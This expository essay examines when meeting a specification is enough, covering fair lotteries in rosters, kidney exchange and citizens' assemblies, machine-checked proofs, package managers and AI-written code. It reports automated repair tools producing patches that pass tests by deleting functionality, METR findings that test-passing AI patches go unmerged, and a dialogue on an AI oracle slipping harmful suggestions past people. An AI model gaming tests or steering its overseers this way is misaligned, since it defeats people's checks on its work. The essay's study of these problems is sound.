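Uniform sampling gives each nurse the extra night a third of the time, because each works twice in six of the eighteen rosters. Over a year, each nurse works about 17 extra nights on average, but chance could easily give one nurse 12 and another 22. A ward that wants equal totals can rotate through ABAC, BABC and CACB, which gives each nurse 17 or 18.

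Choosing each solution with equal probability can still give people unequal chances. Once the ward adds the rule about Ana's Thursdays, twelve rosters remain. Ana works twice in two of them, and Ben and Cal each work twice in five, so uniform sampling gives Ana the extra night one week in six and each of the others five weeks in twelve. The twins have a similar advantage when the school draws one of its four solutions at random, because they get in 75% of the time and each of the other applicants 50% of the time. Demeulemeester and colleagues give the lottery that equalizes these chances. It picks the three single applicants 40% of the time and each of the other solutions 20% of the time, so every child has a 60% chance of getting in.

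Constraints added only for speed can also distort the chances. The earlier symmetry-breaking rule about alphabetical order leaves only ABAC, ABCA and ABCB. If the ward samples uniformly from those, Ana will work twice in a week two-thirds of the time, and Cal never will. Demeulemeester and colleagues warn about this use of symmetry breaking, because a lottery is fair only if it can draw from all the optimal solutions.

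They also tested random serial dictatorship, which puts the people in a random order and goes down the list, giving each person what they want if some optimal solution still allows it. On the ward, the first two nurses on the list would avoid the extra night and the third would get it. Each nurse comes last a third of the time, so the chances are equal again, even with the Thursday rule. In the researchers' experiments, the method did reasonably well on their measures of welfare and took about as long as finding a single optimal solution.

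### Kidney exchange

Some people who need a kidney have a friend or relative who is willing to give one but isn't medically compatible. A kidney exchange programme looks for cycles of these patient-donor pairs in which each donor's kidney goes to the patient in the next pair. It usually aims to maximize the number of transplants, and often many plans reach that maximum.

Farnadi and colleagues counted the optimal kidney exchange plans for 600 test graphs, half from a US dataset and half from a Canadian one, with between 20 and 70 participants each. The smallest US graphs had an average of 256 optimal plans, and the largest had 788,673. Many plans treat the same patients and differ only in who gives a kidney to whom. When plans that treat the same patients are counted as one, the average is 10,953 for the largest US graphs and 2,750 for the largest Canadian ones. These averages may well be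 too low, because the program couldn't list every plan within 30 minutes for about half of the larger graphs.

The researchers say the common practice is to carry out the first optimal plan the solver returns. They compared this with lotteries over all the optimal plans. With the solver's first plan, the worst-off patient's chance of a transplant approached zero in the larger graphs. The lotteries raised that chance considerably without reducing the number of transplants, because they only used optimal plans. By contrast, a constraint that favours hard-to-match patients as a group reduced the average number of transplants in the largest US graphs from 24.33 to 23.67.

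One of their small examples shows how a lottery works. There are three optimal plans, which give kidneys to patients 1, 2 and 3; patients 2, 3 and 4; and patients 3, 4 and 6. Always choosing the first plan leaves patients 4 and 6 with no chance. If each plan has a one-third chance of being chosen, patients 2 and 4 each have a 67% chance of a kidney, and patients 1 and 6 each have a 33% chance. A better lottery leaves out the second plan and gives the other two a 50% chance each. Patient 3 still gets a kidney for certain, and patients 1, 2, 4 and 6 each have a 50% chance.

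Listing the plans takes the most computing time. An integer programming method that excludes each plan as it finds it worked only on graphs with up to 40 participants, while a purpose-built constraint solver handled some with 70. Farnadi and colleagues also tried a shortcut that requires each new plan to include somebody no earlier plan included, which quickly produced a usable set for most graphs. They also found that plans with one transplant fewer than the maximum could together reach 98–99% of all patients. The people running the programme, rather than the solver, have to decide whether it is right to give up a transplant to widen the lottery.

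In a May 2026 paper, Chang and colleagues write that current practice leaves the choice of which pairs get a transplant to "the whims of solvers". They built 25 test pools from the records of a US programme, each with 200 pairs and 10 donors who would give to anyone. For each pool they compared three methods: running the solver as it is, shuffling the variables and constraints first, and using a lottery that makes the lowest chances of a transplant as high as possible. The lottery gave a one in five chance to pairs that the unshuffled solver almost never chose. It took about ten seconds to compute on a laptop, without listing all the plans. Shuffling was almost as fair as the lottery.

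The researchers also simulated what happens over time. A new batch of pairs arrived every 30 days, and those without a match stayed in the pool. In the version that allowed only swaps between two pairs, the results for patients who got a match were:

| Method | Matches | Average wait | Wait that 90% of patients stayed within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver as it is | 1,243.5 | 3.71 months | 11.10 months |
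| Shuffled | 1,243.5 | 3.53 months | 10.43 months |
| Fair lottery | 1,243.4 | 3.52 months | 10.43 months |

Shuffling shortened the average wait by about five days and the 90% figure by about twenty, without reducing the number of transplants. Chang and colleagues suggest that it works because it mixes people left over from earlier months with the new arrivals each time. The gains are modest, but shuffling takes almost no effort. The improvement is also evidence that the unshuffled solver tends to pass over some of the same people month after month.

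The choice among optimal plans matters to patients even when the programme has no preference. *Fairness Without Discrimination* points out that patients with fewer compatible donors are left out more often, so those who lose from an arbitrary pick may already have been at a disadvantage.

### Citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly is a panel of ordinary people, chosen partly by lot, who discuss a question of public policy. The organizers invite thousands of people at random, and some of them volunteer. The volunteers aren't representative, since graduates, for example, volunteer more often than others. Organizers therefore set quotas, such as 19 to 21 women on a panel of 40, and any panel that meets all the quotas is valid.

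In *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies*, Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021) studied how LEGACY, a widely used program, picked from the valid panels. LEGACY chose one person at a time, at random from those who seemed unlikely to make the quotas harder to meet later. As with the formula "x or y", random steps didn't produce equal chances. The researchers ran LEGACY 10,000 times on each of ten real pools from six organizations in Europe and North America and counted how often it selected each volunteer. They then computed each volunteer's chance of selection under their own program, LEXIMIN, which makes the lowest chance as high as the quotas allow, then the second lowest, and so on.

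Five of the ten pools show the range:

| Organizer | Volunteers | Places | Average chance | Lowest chance with LEGACY | Lowest chance with LEXIMIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sortition Foundation (largest pool) | 1,727 | 110 | 6.4% | at most 0.03% | 2.6% |
| Center for Climate Assemblies | 825 | 75 | 9.1% | at most 0.03% | 2.4% |
| Healthy Democracy | 239 | 30 | 12.6% | at most 0.09% | 5.1% |
| Nexus | 342 | 170 | 49.7% | at most 2.24% | 32.5% |
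| MASS LBP | 70 | 24 | 34.3% | at most 14.9% | 20.0% |

The figures for LEGACY are upper limits with 99% confidence. Some volunteers had almost no chance of being selected under LEGACY in every pool except the last, where the quotas ruled out few panels. The quotas can't explain this, because LEXIMIN met the same quotas and gave everybody at least 26% of the average chance. In the median pool, 46% of the volunteers had a lower chance under LEGACY than anyone had under LEXIMIN.

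LEGACY mostly passed over people who belonged to several groups that were overrepresented in the pool. A rough calculation by Flanigan and colleagues showed that even if such people volunteer more readily, their overall chance of serving would still be unfair. In the median pool, the least likely volunteer's chance of being selected was less than a hundredth of the average. To make up for that, such people would have to volunteer 100 times as often as others, which is impossible when 2–5% of invited people respond on average. The same kinds of people would probably lose out in one assembly after another, even though each panel met every condition its organizers had set.

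LEXIMIN finds the fairest lottery over the valid panels without listing them all. It starts with a few panels, works out the fairest lottery over them, and uses an integer programming solver to look for another panel that would make the lottery fairer. It repeats this until no such panel exists, then draws from the lottery. This took between one second and 67 minutes on a 2017 laptop. By June 2021, the Sortition Foundation had used LEXIMIN for more than 40 panels. For an assembly in Michigan, the organizers turned the result into 1,000 numbered panels and drew the three digits of the chosen panel's number live, so volunteers could check how many of the panels they were on.

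*Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) reports that volunteers can manipulate LEXIMIN by misreporting facts about themselves, because it raises low chances without regard for high ones. Paul Gölz, one of LEXIMIN's designers, has since worked on an alternative. De Azevedo and Gölz (2026), in *Maximally Random Sortition*, point out that LEXIMIN's lottery contains only a few panels, so one volunteer's selection can be closely tied to another's. Even when everyone's chances are specified, many different lotteries produce those chances, and details of the code determine which one the program uses.

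Their program MAXENTROPY removes this choice by making every valid panel equally likely. It does this by counting valid panels efficiently, because drawing people at random until a panel met all the quotas would take far too long. It worked for 78 of 86 real selection problems, and the other eight had unusually many quotas. As on the ward, making panels equally likely didn't give everyone the same chance of being chosen, and MAXENTROPY ranked between LEGACY and LEXIMIN on fairness to individuals. A second version first fixes each person's chance and then makes the draw as random as possible within those limits.

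De Azevedo and Gölz also tested what happens when organizers forget a category of quotas, such as age. They removed one category and checked how often the selected panels still met its quotas by chance. Panels from both of their programs did so more often than panels from programs of LEXIMIN's type, whose lotteries contain only a few panels. For a fair number of the missing quotas, none of those few panels met them, so the chance of success was zero.

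## Which tasks really accept any solution?

Kidney exchanges and citizens' assemblies have many satisfying solutions, and people care which one is chosen. The tasks that come closest to accepting any solution are those where only one exists, or where the user mainly wants to know that one exists.

### Sudoku, bugs and coloured numbers

A proper Sudoku has exactly one solution. The usual puzzle has nine rows, but a version with four is easier to follow. Each row, column and 2 × 2 corner block has to contain the numbers 1 to 4. There are 288 ways to fill an empty grid, so specifying one takes 8.17 bits. The four clues below leave two possible grids, so specifying one then takes one bit.

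| | Clues | One solution | The other solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 · · · | 1 2 3 4 | 1 3 4 2 |
| Row 2 | · 4 · · | 3 4 1 2 | 2 4 3 1 |
| Row 3 | · · · 3 | 2 1 4 3 | 4 2 1 3 |
| Row 4 | · · 2 · | 4 3 2 1 | 3 1 2 4 |

The bottom-left block needs a 1. The first column already has a 1, so the block's 1 must go in the second column, in row 3 or row 4. Either choice determines every other number. If the setter adds a 2 beside the 1 in the top row, only the left-hand solution remains, and every correct solver will return it.

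A unique solution can still be the wrong one. If a newspaper misprints that fifth clue as a 3, the puzzle still has exactly one solution, but it is the other grid, which won't match the answer in the next day's paper.

Engineers use model checking to look for bugs in a software design. They describe how the system can move from one state to the next, and a program searches for a sequence of steps that ends in a state that should never occur. There may be many such sequences, but finding one is usually enough. The formula can be the same as the one for planning, with the error state in place of the goal.

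Suppose an account holds $100, and deposits of $10 and $20 arrive together. For each deposit, the bank's software reads the balance and then writes back the new one. These four steps can happen in six orders. In two of them, one deposit finishes before the other starts, and the account ends with $130. In the other four, the software reads $100 for both deposits before it writes either result, so the second write replaces the first and the account ends with $110 or $120. Any one of those four orders is enough to prove that the design has a bug.

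An engineer who wants to find every bug needs more than one counterexample, though. A counterexample also applies only to the model. If the model allows two deposits to be processed at once but the real bank never does this, a failure that depends on it can't happen at the bank.

Mathematics has purer examples. In the 1980s, Ronald Graham asked whether every whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no Pythagorean triple (three whole numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5) is all one colour. Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek answered this in 2016 with a SAT solver. They used one true/false variable for each number and two clauses for each triple, one to forbid all red and one to forbid all blue. For the numbers up to 7824, this gives 18,930 clauses, and the solver found a valid colouring.

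Any valid colouring of the numbers up to 7824 will do, because a single example proves that one exists, and a computer can check it in a moment. More than a thousand of the numbers belong to no triple in that range, so each can take either colour. This leaves over 1,000 bits of choice that don't affect the proof.

No valid colouring exists for the numbers up to 7825. There are seven pairs of smaller numbers whose squares add up to 7825², including 625 and 7800, and 5180 and 5865. In every valid colouring up to 7824, at least one of these pairs is all red and at least one is all blue, so 7825 can't be either colour. An example can't show that every colouring fails, so Heule and colleagues needed a proof, though again any valid one would do. They split the problem into about a million cases, ran 800 processors for about two days and recorded a proof of nearly 200 terabytes.

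### Proofs checked by machine

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, usually by computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. Many mathematicians now use the programming language Lean for this. The specification consists of the theorem's statement and the rules for a valid proof, and any proof that meets it establishes the theorem. Every theorem has infinitely many proofs, if only because one can always add a pointless step, but the choice among them does not affect whether the theorem is true.

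The largest example so far is the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns where a function called zeta equals zero and has consequences for how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof made with the company's AI model Claude. It consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified it after four checks:

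- The formal statement of the hypothesis is correct. It is part of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, and experts had vetted it.
- The code compiles, as dozens of people confirmed.
- The theorem that the code proves is exactly Mathlib's statement, according to two independent comparison tools.
- Several separate proof checkers accept the proof.

The last check guards against bugs in Lean itself, which has had a bug that could let its checker accept an invalid proof. Two of the checkers have been formally proved not to accept invalid proofs, assuming that set theory is sound. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports another check, which compiled all 175,187 files and found that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

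Any valid proof will do for someone who only wants to know whether the Riemann hypothesis is true. Most mathematicians also want a proof to help them understand the problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute writes in *Navier-Stokes Equation*, a page about one of its million-dollar prize problems, that a proof gives "not only certitude, but also understanding". The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) wrote in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term* that solving such problems is "only a proxy goal" for developing understanding and insight.

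A machine-checked proof can be nearly impossible to read. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who worked with Alpöge on equations of fluid flow, calls the first AI-generated proof that Alpöge sent "the most horrendous I have ever read".

*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Alpöge released no readable paper on the hypothesis because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Rubinstein has started a guide with the help of AI models. Its second version, from 22 November, has 265 pages and reduces the hypothesis to thirteen others that it doesn't prove outright.

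So if understanding counts towards what a user would endorse, many valid proofs are not acceptable solutions. They are still useful, because people can study and shorten a proof once they know it is correct. Tao worries that this may not happen. eChai's *The Navier-Stokes Week AI* (2026) summarizes a scenario he posted in early September, in which a company runs the whole search privately, so it technically solves a problem but adds almost nothing to mathematics. The full proof of the Riemann hypothesis, at least, is public, and mathematicians can ask its author about it.

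### A correct proof of an easier problem

A proof checker only tests a proof against the formal statement. If the statement leaves out a condition, the proof can be valid and still not answer the question people had in mind.

Some omissions make a statement false. Fermat's Last Theorem holds that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. In the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a two-line Lean version that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement, but its checker will reject any attempted proof.

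Omissions that make a problem easier are harder to notice. Erdős problem 124 is one of more than a thousand problems by the mathematician Paul Erdős that a public website collects. In one case of it, you take the bases 3, 4 and 7 and list all their powers in order, counting 1 as a power of each:

1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27, 49, …

The question is whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of entries from this list, with each entry used at most once. The general problem allows any set of bases d, each at least 3, for which the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1. Here the fractions are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, which add up to exactly 1.

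By a known result, Brown's criterion, every positive whole number is such a sum if each entry is at most one more than the sum of all the entries before it. For an entry x, the earlier powers of any one base d (1, d, d² and so on) add up to at least (x − 1)/(d − 1), because the next power of d is at least x. Adding this up over all the bases gives at least x − 1, so the criterion holds.

The proof is short because the list includes the 1s. A harder version, from an earlier paper, leaves out the smallest powers. Without the 1s, the list starts 3, 4, 7, 9, and no sum equals 1, 2, 5, 6 or 8. The proof then has to show that such gaps eventually stop.

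In November 2025, Harmonic's AI system Aristotle solved the easier version and formalized its proof in Lean. Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes Tao's explanation that Erdős had "omitted a key hypothesis", which nobody noticed until Aristotle found the solution within hours. In the discussion *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025), Buzzard asked for someone who knew the Erdős problems to confirm the formal statement "before everyone goes crazy".

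Sometimes a misreading is easy to repair. The website gave a vague wording of problem 728, which is about when one product of factorials divides another. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), a write-up of Aristotle's Lean proof, recounts that Kevin Barreto announced a solution to one reading on 4 January 2026. By the next day, forum participants had agreed on the intended reading, and Barreto asked another model, GPT-5.2 Pro, to extend the argument to that reading. The problem now counts as solved.

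*Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a collection of open problems stated in Lean, sorts formal statements that miss the intended meaning into three types. The translation may be wrong, the original text may lack detail, or the original text may not match what its author meant. Problem 978 took several attempts to state correctly. For certain polynomials f of degree k, it asks whether infinitely many values f(n) are not divisible by the (k − 2)th power of any prime. The original wording allowed k = 3, which would require that no prime divides f(n). Only 1 and −1 have no prime divisors, so the answer would be a trivial "no". The revised version requires k to be greater than 3 and adds other conditions.

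Google DeepMind had an AI system attempt 700 Erdős problems, and experts graded 200 of its candidate solutions. Only 6.5% of these were "meaningfully correct", according to *LeanMarathon* (2026), a paper on translating proofs into Lean. By DeepMind's count, 63 of the 200 were technically correct, but 50 of those solved the problem under an interpretation Erdős hadn't intended. The proofs were written in ordinary language rather than Lean, but checking them by machine under the same interpretations wouldn't have caught the mistake.

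Sometimes the formal statement isn't meant to match the paper's main result. In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated papers. Buzzard writes that for around 38 of the 290 results that came with Lean code, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily assume it did.

Checking a statement can take a lot of work. The company Axiom formalized the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The definitions behind its statement take up around 5,600 lines of AI-generated code. Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked them all, and considers the existence of the proof by far the best evidence that the statement is right. The proof is reasonable evidence, since many errors in a definition would make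 the theorem false and therefore unprovable. But it wouldn't reveal an error like the one in problem 124, which made the statement easier to prove.

### Navier–Stokes, with and without a force

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can "blow up", which means that its speed grows without limit in a finite time. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for an answer. The official problem statement, Fefferman's *Existence and Smoothness of the Navier–Stokes Equation*, asks for a proof of any one of four statements. Apart from technical conditions on energy and on behaviour far away, they are:

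| Statement | Setting | Outside force | What to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | All of space | None | Every smooth starting flow stays smooth forever |
| B | Space that repeats like a tiling | None | Every smooth starting flow stays smooth forever |
| C | All of space | Any smooth force | Some starting flow and force have no solution that stays smooth forever |
| D | Space that repeats like a tiling | Any smooth force | Some starting flow and force have no solution that stays smooth forever |

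Fefferman offered these options to give "reasonable leeway to solvers while retaining the heart of the problem". A and C could both be true, even though they look like opposite answers to one question. A only concerns flows without an outside force, while C lets the solver design one.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on 8 September 2026, announced a proof of statements C and D with a Lean formalization. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. In the proof, the fluid starts at rest and is acted on by a smooth force, which the official problem statement permits. A shrinking vortex then speeds up without limit while its energy stays finite. OpenAI had given A and B to some groups of agents and C and D to others, so the agents did not substitute an easier problem for the one they received.

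Many experts had nevertheless been thinking of a different problem. Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* explains that most of them write the equations without a force because they assumed it made no difference to whether a blowup was possible. In *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, Howlett quotes the mathematician Luis Silvestre, who agrees that the proof settles the Clay problem but says that "the most important problem is unsolved". The objection is that the blowup depends on a contrived force, when mathematicians wanted to know whether a fluid could blow up by itself. On 17 September, three mathematicians posted a proof that OpenAI's method could never work without the force.

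Others defended the use of a force. Diego Córdoba, who had developed the strategy behind the proof with Luis Martínez-Zoroa, told Howlett that all known fluids are under some kind of external force, so including one "makes complete sense". Fefferman told Quanta Magazine he was "thrilled that the problem was solved".

On 20 November 2026, Tao reported in the post *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity…* that Alpöge and Buckmaster had proved blowup without outside force, with heavy use of AI and a Lean formalization. They took a different route from OpenAI's. They used a computer to build an approximate flow that repeats its pattern at ever smaller scales, then proved that an exact solution lies close to it.

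This proof also fits Fefferman's statement, because zero counts as a smooth force. An unforced blowup therefore proves C or D, depending on the setting, and also disproves A or B. The September proof left A and B open.

Both proofs satisfy the official problem description, but for Silvestre only the unforced kind answers the main question. Whether the official specification was sufficient depends on whose question it was meant to capture. The Clay Mathematics Institute's prize rules accept only a solution to the problem as officially described, which favours the September proof. Under the same rules, the institute decides whether a solution has "satisfactorily answered the questions raised" by that description, but only after at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. In its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026), the institute wrote on 11 September that the problem had "apparently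 been settled" and hoped for new human understanding. OpenAI doesn't intend to claim the prize.

### The provability oracle

Suppose people have stated a theorem correctly and want only a valid proof. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the risks of advanced AI, wrote a dialogue about how useful a system that finds such proofs would be. Alice tries to design a powerful AI that is safe because it only answers questions, and Bob keeps finding ways its answers could do harm. They end up with a "provability oracle". People choose theorems in advance, and the oracle tries to prove them from the standard axioms of set theory. A separate program checks each proof and reports only whether it is valid.

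Bob agrees that this might be safe. People have already chosen the theorem, and the checker rejects invalid proofs, so the AI has almost no way to influence what happens next. But Bob thinks the system is now useless. When Alice suggests asking it about the Riemann hypothesis, he asks how that would save the world. Researchers at MIRI rarely know which theorem they need, because most of their work is finding it. If they had always had the oracle, some areas of mathematics might be decades ahead, but their own field would be perhaps a month ahead.

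Alice then proposes that the AI could also suggest theorems. Bob objects that the AI could use its suggestions to slip in something harmful. The oracle was safe because people chose the question, and this change would let the AI choose it.

The results of 2026 support Bob's remark about mathematics. AI systems have now proved the Riemann hypothesis and settled Navier–Stokes, two precisely stated problems that people had cared about for decades. Neither result shows how to build a safe AI, so Bob's claim about MIRI's own work still stands. But if "useful" includes advancing mathematics, the dialogue's verdict of "useless" was too harsh.

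These systems are also more useful to mathematicians than the oracle, which only answers yes or no. They produce full proofs, and the ideas in those proofs may turn out to be worth more than the theorems. Proving a theorem also partly involves working out what to prove, because a long proof needs many intermediate results that a person or program has to think of. However, once people use the ideas in a proof, its validity no longer guarantees that every use of it is acceptable.

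People still chose the main questions. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) tested five AI systems on 68 open Erdős problems, with a budget of $300 for each attempt and a formal check of every solution. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four systems solved none. That is roughly $10,000 per solved problem, which is cheap for a result worth publishing in a high-level journal. But according to the study, the test measures the ability to solve problems, "not to find them", and Erdős was as famous for the questions he posed as for his proofs.

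## How often does meeting the specification suffice in practice?

Nobody appears to have counted how many real tasks have sufficient specifications. Counting them would be hard, because someone would have to search each task's solutions, perhaps millions of them, for one that the user finds unacceptable. The evidence is therefore indirect. Researchers have compared different solutions to the same constraints, asked experts to judge code that had already passed its tests, and searched for bugs in programs that came with proofs of correctness.

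### Installing software

A package manager installs a program along with the other software it needs. Each piece of software is a package and may have dependencies, which are packages that must also be installed, and conflicts, which are packages that must not be.

*OPIUM* (Tucker, Shuffelton and colleagues, 2007) turns package installation into a SAT problem. Each package gets a variable that is true if the package is installed. "Package a needs b" becomes the clause "not a, or b", and "d conflicts with e" becomes "not d, or not e".

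In the paper's example, a user who has package z wants to add package a. Package a needs b, c and z, and b needs d. Package c needs d or e, and also f or g. Packages d and e conflict. Another package, y, needs z. The solver therefore has to add b, c and d along with a, and leave out e. It can add f, g or both, with or without y, so there are six satisfying solutions. If f is 5 MB, g is 2 MB and every other package is 1 MB, the downloads range from 6 MB to 12 MB. Half of the solutions install y, even though no package needs it.

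Tucker and colleagues therefore let the user add an objective, such as the smallest download or the most popular packages. If the user asks for the smallest download, only one of the six solutions remains, the one that includes g but not f or y.

An objective matters even more when the solver may remove packages. If the user in the example already had e, the solver would have to remove it to make room for d. But a formula that allows removals also allows the solver to delete every package that a doesn't need. OPIUM avoids this by removing as few packages as possible.

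The researchers compared OPIUM with apt-get, the standard installer on Debian Linux. They replayed 52,668 installation attempts by 600 users of Linspire, a commercial version of Linux. In 322 attempts, or about 0.6% of the total, apt-get failed to find a solution that existed. About 23.3% of the 600 users had at least one such failure, and the researchers report that the same share of Debian users would be affected at some point. This figure doesn't measure how many users disliked the solutions they got.

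In the same experiment, apt-get removed more packages than OPIUM in 209 (0.4%) of its 52,311 successful attempts. In about 4.4% of them, OPIUM found a smaller download, by 2 MB on average. The worst case was an attempt to install the programming language OCaml. apt-get removed 61 packages, including the Linux kernel, without which the computer couldn't restart. OPIUM's solution kept the kernel and removed only 21 or 22 packages (the paper gives both figures).

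By these measures, apt-get's solution was nearly always about as good as the best one, but occasionally disastrous. Because apt-get searched using its own rules of thumb, the figures don't show how bad an arbitrary satisfying solution would be. Tucker and colleagues also counted packages and megabytes without asking users what they thought, and a user may care more about one particular package than about twenty others.

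### Two valid sets of packages

In NPM, the most widely used package manager for JavaScript, a project's specification is scattered across the packages it uses. Each package lists the versions of other packages that it can work with, so a single project may depend on constraints that hundreds of people wrote. NPM searches greedily, taking what looks best at each step without going back to look for a better combination.

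*Flexible and Optimal Dependency Management via Max-SMT* (Pinckney, Cassano and colleagues, 2022) presents MaxNPM, a replacement for NPM. It starts with a graph of every version of every package the project might need. An SMT solver then selects versions so that each one's dependencies are also present in a permitted version. The user can rank several objectives, including newer versions, fewer packages, fewer duplicates and fewer known security flaws.

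The researchers had to define these objectives carefully. To favour new versions, MaxNPM gives each package an oldness score from 0 for the newest version to 1 for the oldest, and minimizes the total. Minimizing the average could have led the solver to add unnecessary packages. Suppose a project has one package with a score of 0.5. Adding the newest version of a package it doesn't need would halve the average but leave the total at 0.5.

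Pinckney and colleagues tested MaxNPM on the 1,000 most downloaded NPM packages. Among those with dependencies, it chose newer dependencies than NPM for 14% and older ones for 5%. When its first priority was to minimize the number of packages, it used fewer than NPM for 21%. For the package "assert", choosing slightly older versions of three direct dependencies eliminated 33 of its 43 indirect dependencies. On a separate set of 715 packages with known security problems, MaxNPM left fewer or less severe flaws than NPM's repair tool in 235 cases, although both tools ran successfully on only 472.

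A solution can be acceptable even if a better one exists, so these figures are only weak evidence about whether meeting the specification is enough. Another part of the study comes much closer to testing this. The researchers ran 735 packages' own tests once with NPM's choice of dependencies and once with MaxNPM's. If the version constraints were sufficient, any choice that obeyed them should have worked.

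| Result of the package's tests | Packages |
|---|---|
| Pass with both choices | 77% |
| Fail with both choices | 17% |
| Pass only with NPM's choice | 38 (5%) |
| Pass only with MaxNPM's choice | 7 (1%) |

Forty-five packages, or about 6%, worked with the dependencies chosen by either NPM or MaxNPM, but not both. Where only MaxNPM's choice failed, the researchers think the package authors probably set too few constraints. An author who used only NPM would have had no reason to notice the missing constraints.

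The 6% figure probably underestimates how many of these specifications are incomplete. The researchers tried only two solutions for each package, though many have far more, and tests don't catch every problem. The sample also consists of popular, actively maintained packages. On the other hand, some tests fail at random, so a few of the 45 may be false alarms.

### Steam or the desktop

In 2021, Linus Sebastian of the YouTube channel Linus Tech Tips was filming his attempt to switch to Linux for gaming when a package manager's solution removed his desktop. He had installed Pop!_OS, a version of Linux from the computer company System76, and wanted to add Steam, a shop and launcher for games. The graphical software shop failed to install Steam, so he typed the command for APT, the package manager that includes apt-get.

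GamingOnLinux (2021) quotes an explanation from Jeremy Soller, an engineer at System76. Steam is a 32-bit program, and the 32-bit version of one of System76's packages had never reached the company's package server. To satisfy Steam's dependencies, APT had to replace that package with the version from Ubuntu, on which System76 bases Pop!_OS. This meant removing other Pop!_OS packages, including the desktop.

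APT listed the changes, warned that they included essential packages, and prompted the user to type "Yes, do as I say!" to continue. He typed it, and APT removed his desktop environment.

The solver's solution met the specification, since Steam's dependencies were all present and no two packages conflicted. APT had a record of which packages were essential, but it used that record to trigger a warning, and the solver could still remove them.

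A confirmation prompt only helps if the user understands what the solver is about to do. The user agreed to the result, but that didn't make it acceptable, since somebody who wants to play games wouldn't knowingly give up the desktop. GamingOnLinux thought the warning should have been pretty clear, though it later acknowledged that APT's messages could easily confuse people.

System76 first changed its copy of APT so that users wouldn't see the prompt unless they had added a special file. APT's own developers then went further, according to GamingOnLinux's *APT 2.3.12 package manager released, will no longer let you break everything* (2021). From version 2.3.12 on, the solver doesn't try to remove essential or protected packages, and the user has to resolve the dependency problem by hand. Users can still override this rule, but the error message doesn't explain how. APT now refuses some requests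 that it would once have carried out, which would have been the correct response in the Steam case.

APT 3.0, from 2025, introduced a new solver that backtracks when a choice leads to a dead end, so the OPIUM study's finding that APT missed solutions applies to an older design.

We can't tell from the Pop!_OS case how often such things happen. It became well known because a popular presenter was filming, whereas researchers discovered the OCaml case only when they replayed a user's installations.

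### Code that passes its tests

Programmers seldom write down everything a program should do, but they often write tests, which run the program on chosen inputs and check that it gives the expected results. If a computer writes the code, the tests can serve as the specification, and any code that passes them is a satisfying solution.

An early system of this kind, GenProg, repaired faulty programs by making random changes until the tests passed. In 2015, Zichao Qi, Fan Long, Sara Achour and Martin Rinard re-examined the patches (changes to the code) that GenProg and two similar systems produced. Most of the patches failed the tests but had been accepted because the scripts that ran the tests contained errors. Few of those that passed were correct. The overwhelming majority of all the patches amounted to deleting some of what the program did. For example, if a program crashes when it saves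 a file, removing the save function stops the crash.

GenProg searched with very little information about what the code was for, so its record isn't a guide to how current AI models behave. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has twice compared test results with human judgment of AI-written code.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) covers 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, attempted them without seeing the tests that human developers had written, and passed those tests in 38% of attempts (±19 percentage points). METR's staff then read 15 of its patches and found none ready to merge into the project, including the four that had passed the tests.

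One of those four had a fault in its main function. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and three had problems with formatting or similar conventions. The reviewers estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each one. The original developers had spent an average of 1.3 hours on a whole task, so the AI model had done a good part of the work.

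Tests can miss differences between solutions, as one task shows. The task was to write a function that cuts a piece out of a text without splitting emoji and other characters that a computer stores in several parts. The human developer's version doesn't check that its inputs are of the right type. The AI model's version does, and reports an error if they aren't. It also builds a list of where every character ends, which uses memory. The human's 26 tests never supply an input of the wrong type or measure memory use, so they can't distinguish between these designs, though the people who maintain the project may well prefer one.

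This study is too small to give a useful rate for patches that pass their tests. The reviewers also weren't the projects' own maintainers, and both projects have unusually high standards.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports a larger study with project maintainers. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 issues from open-source projects, each with tests that automatically grade an AI system's patch. Four maintainers from three of these projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 issues. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. METR didn't tell the maintainers which patches were AI-written.

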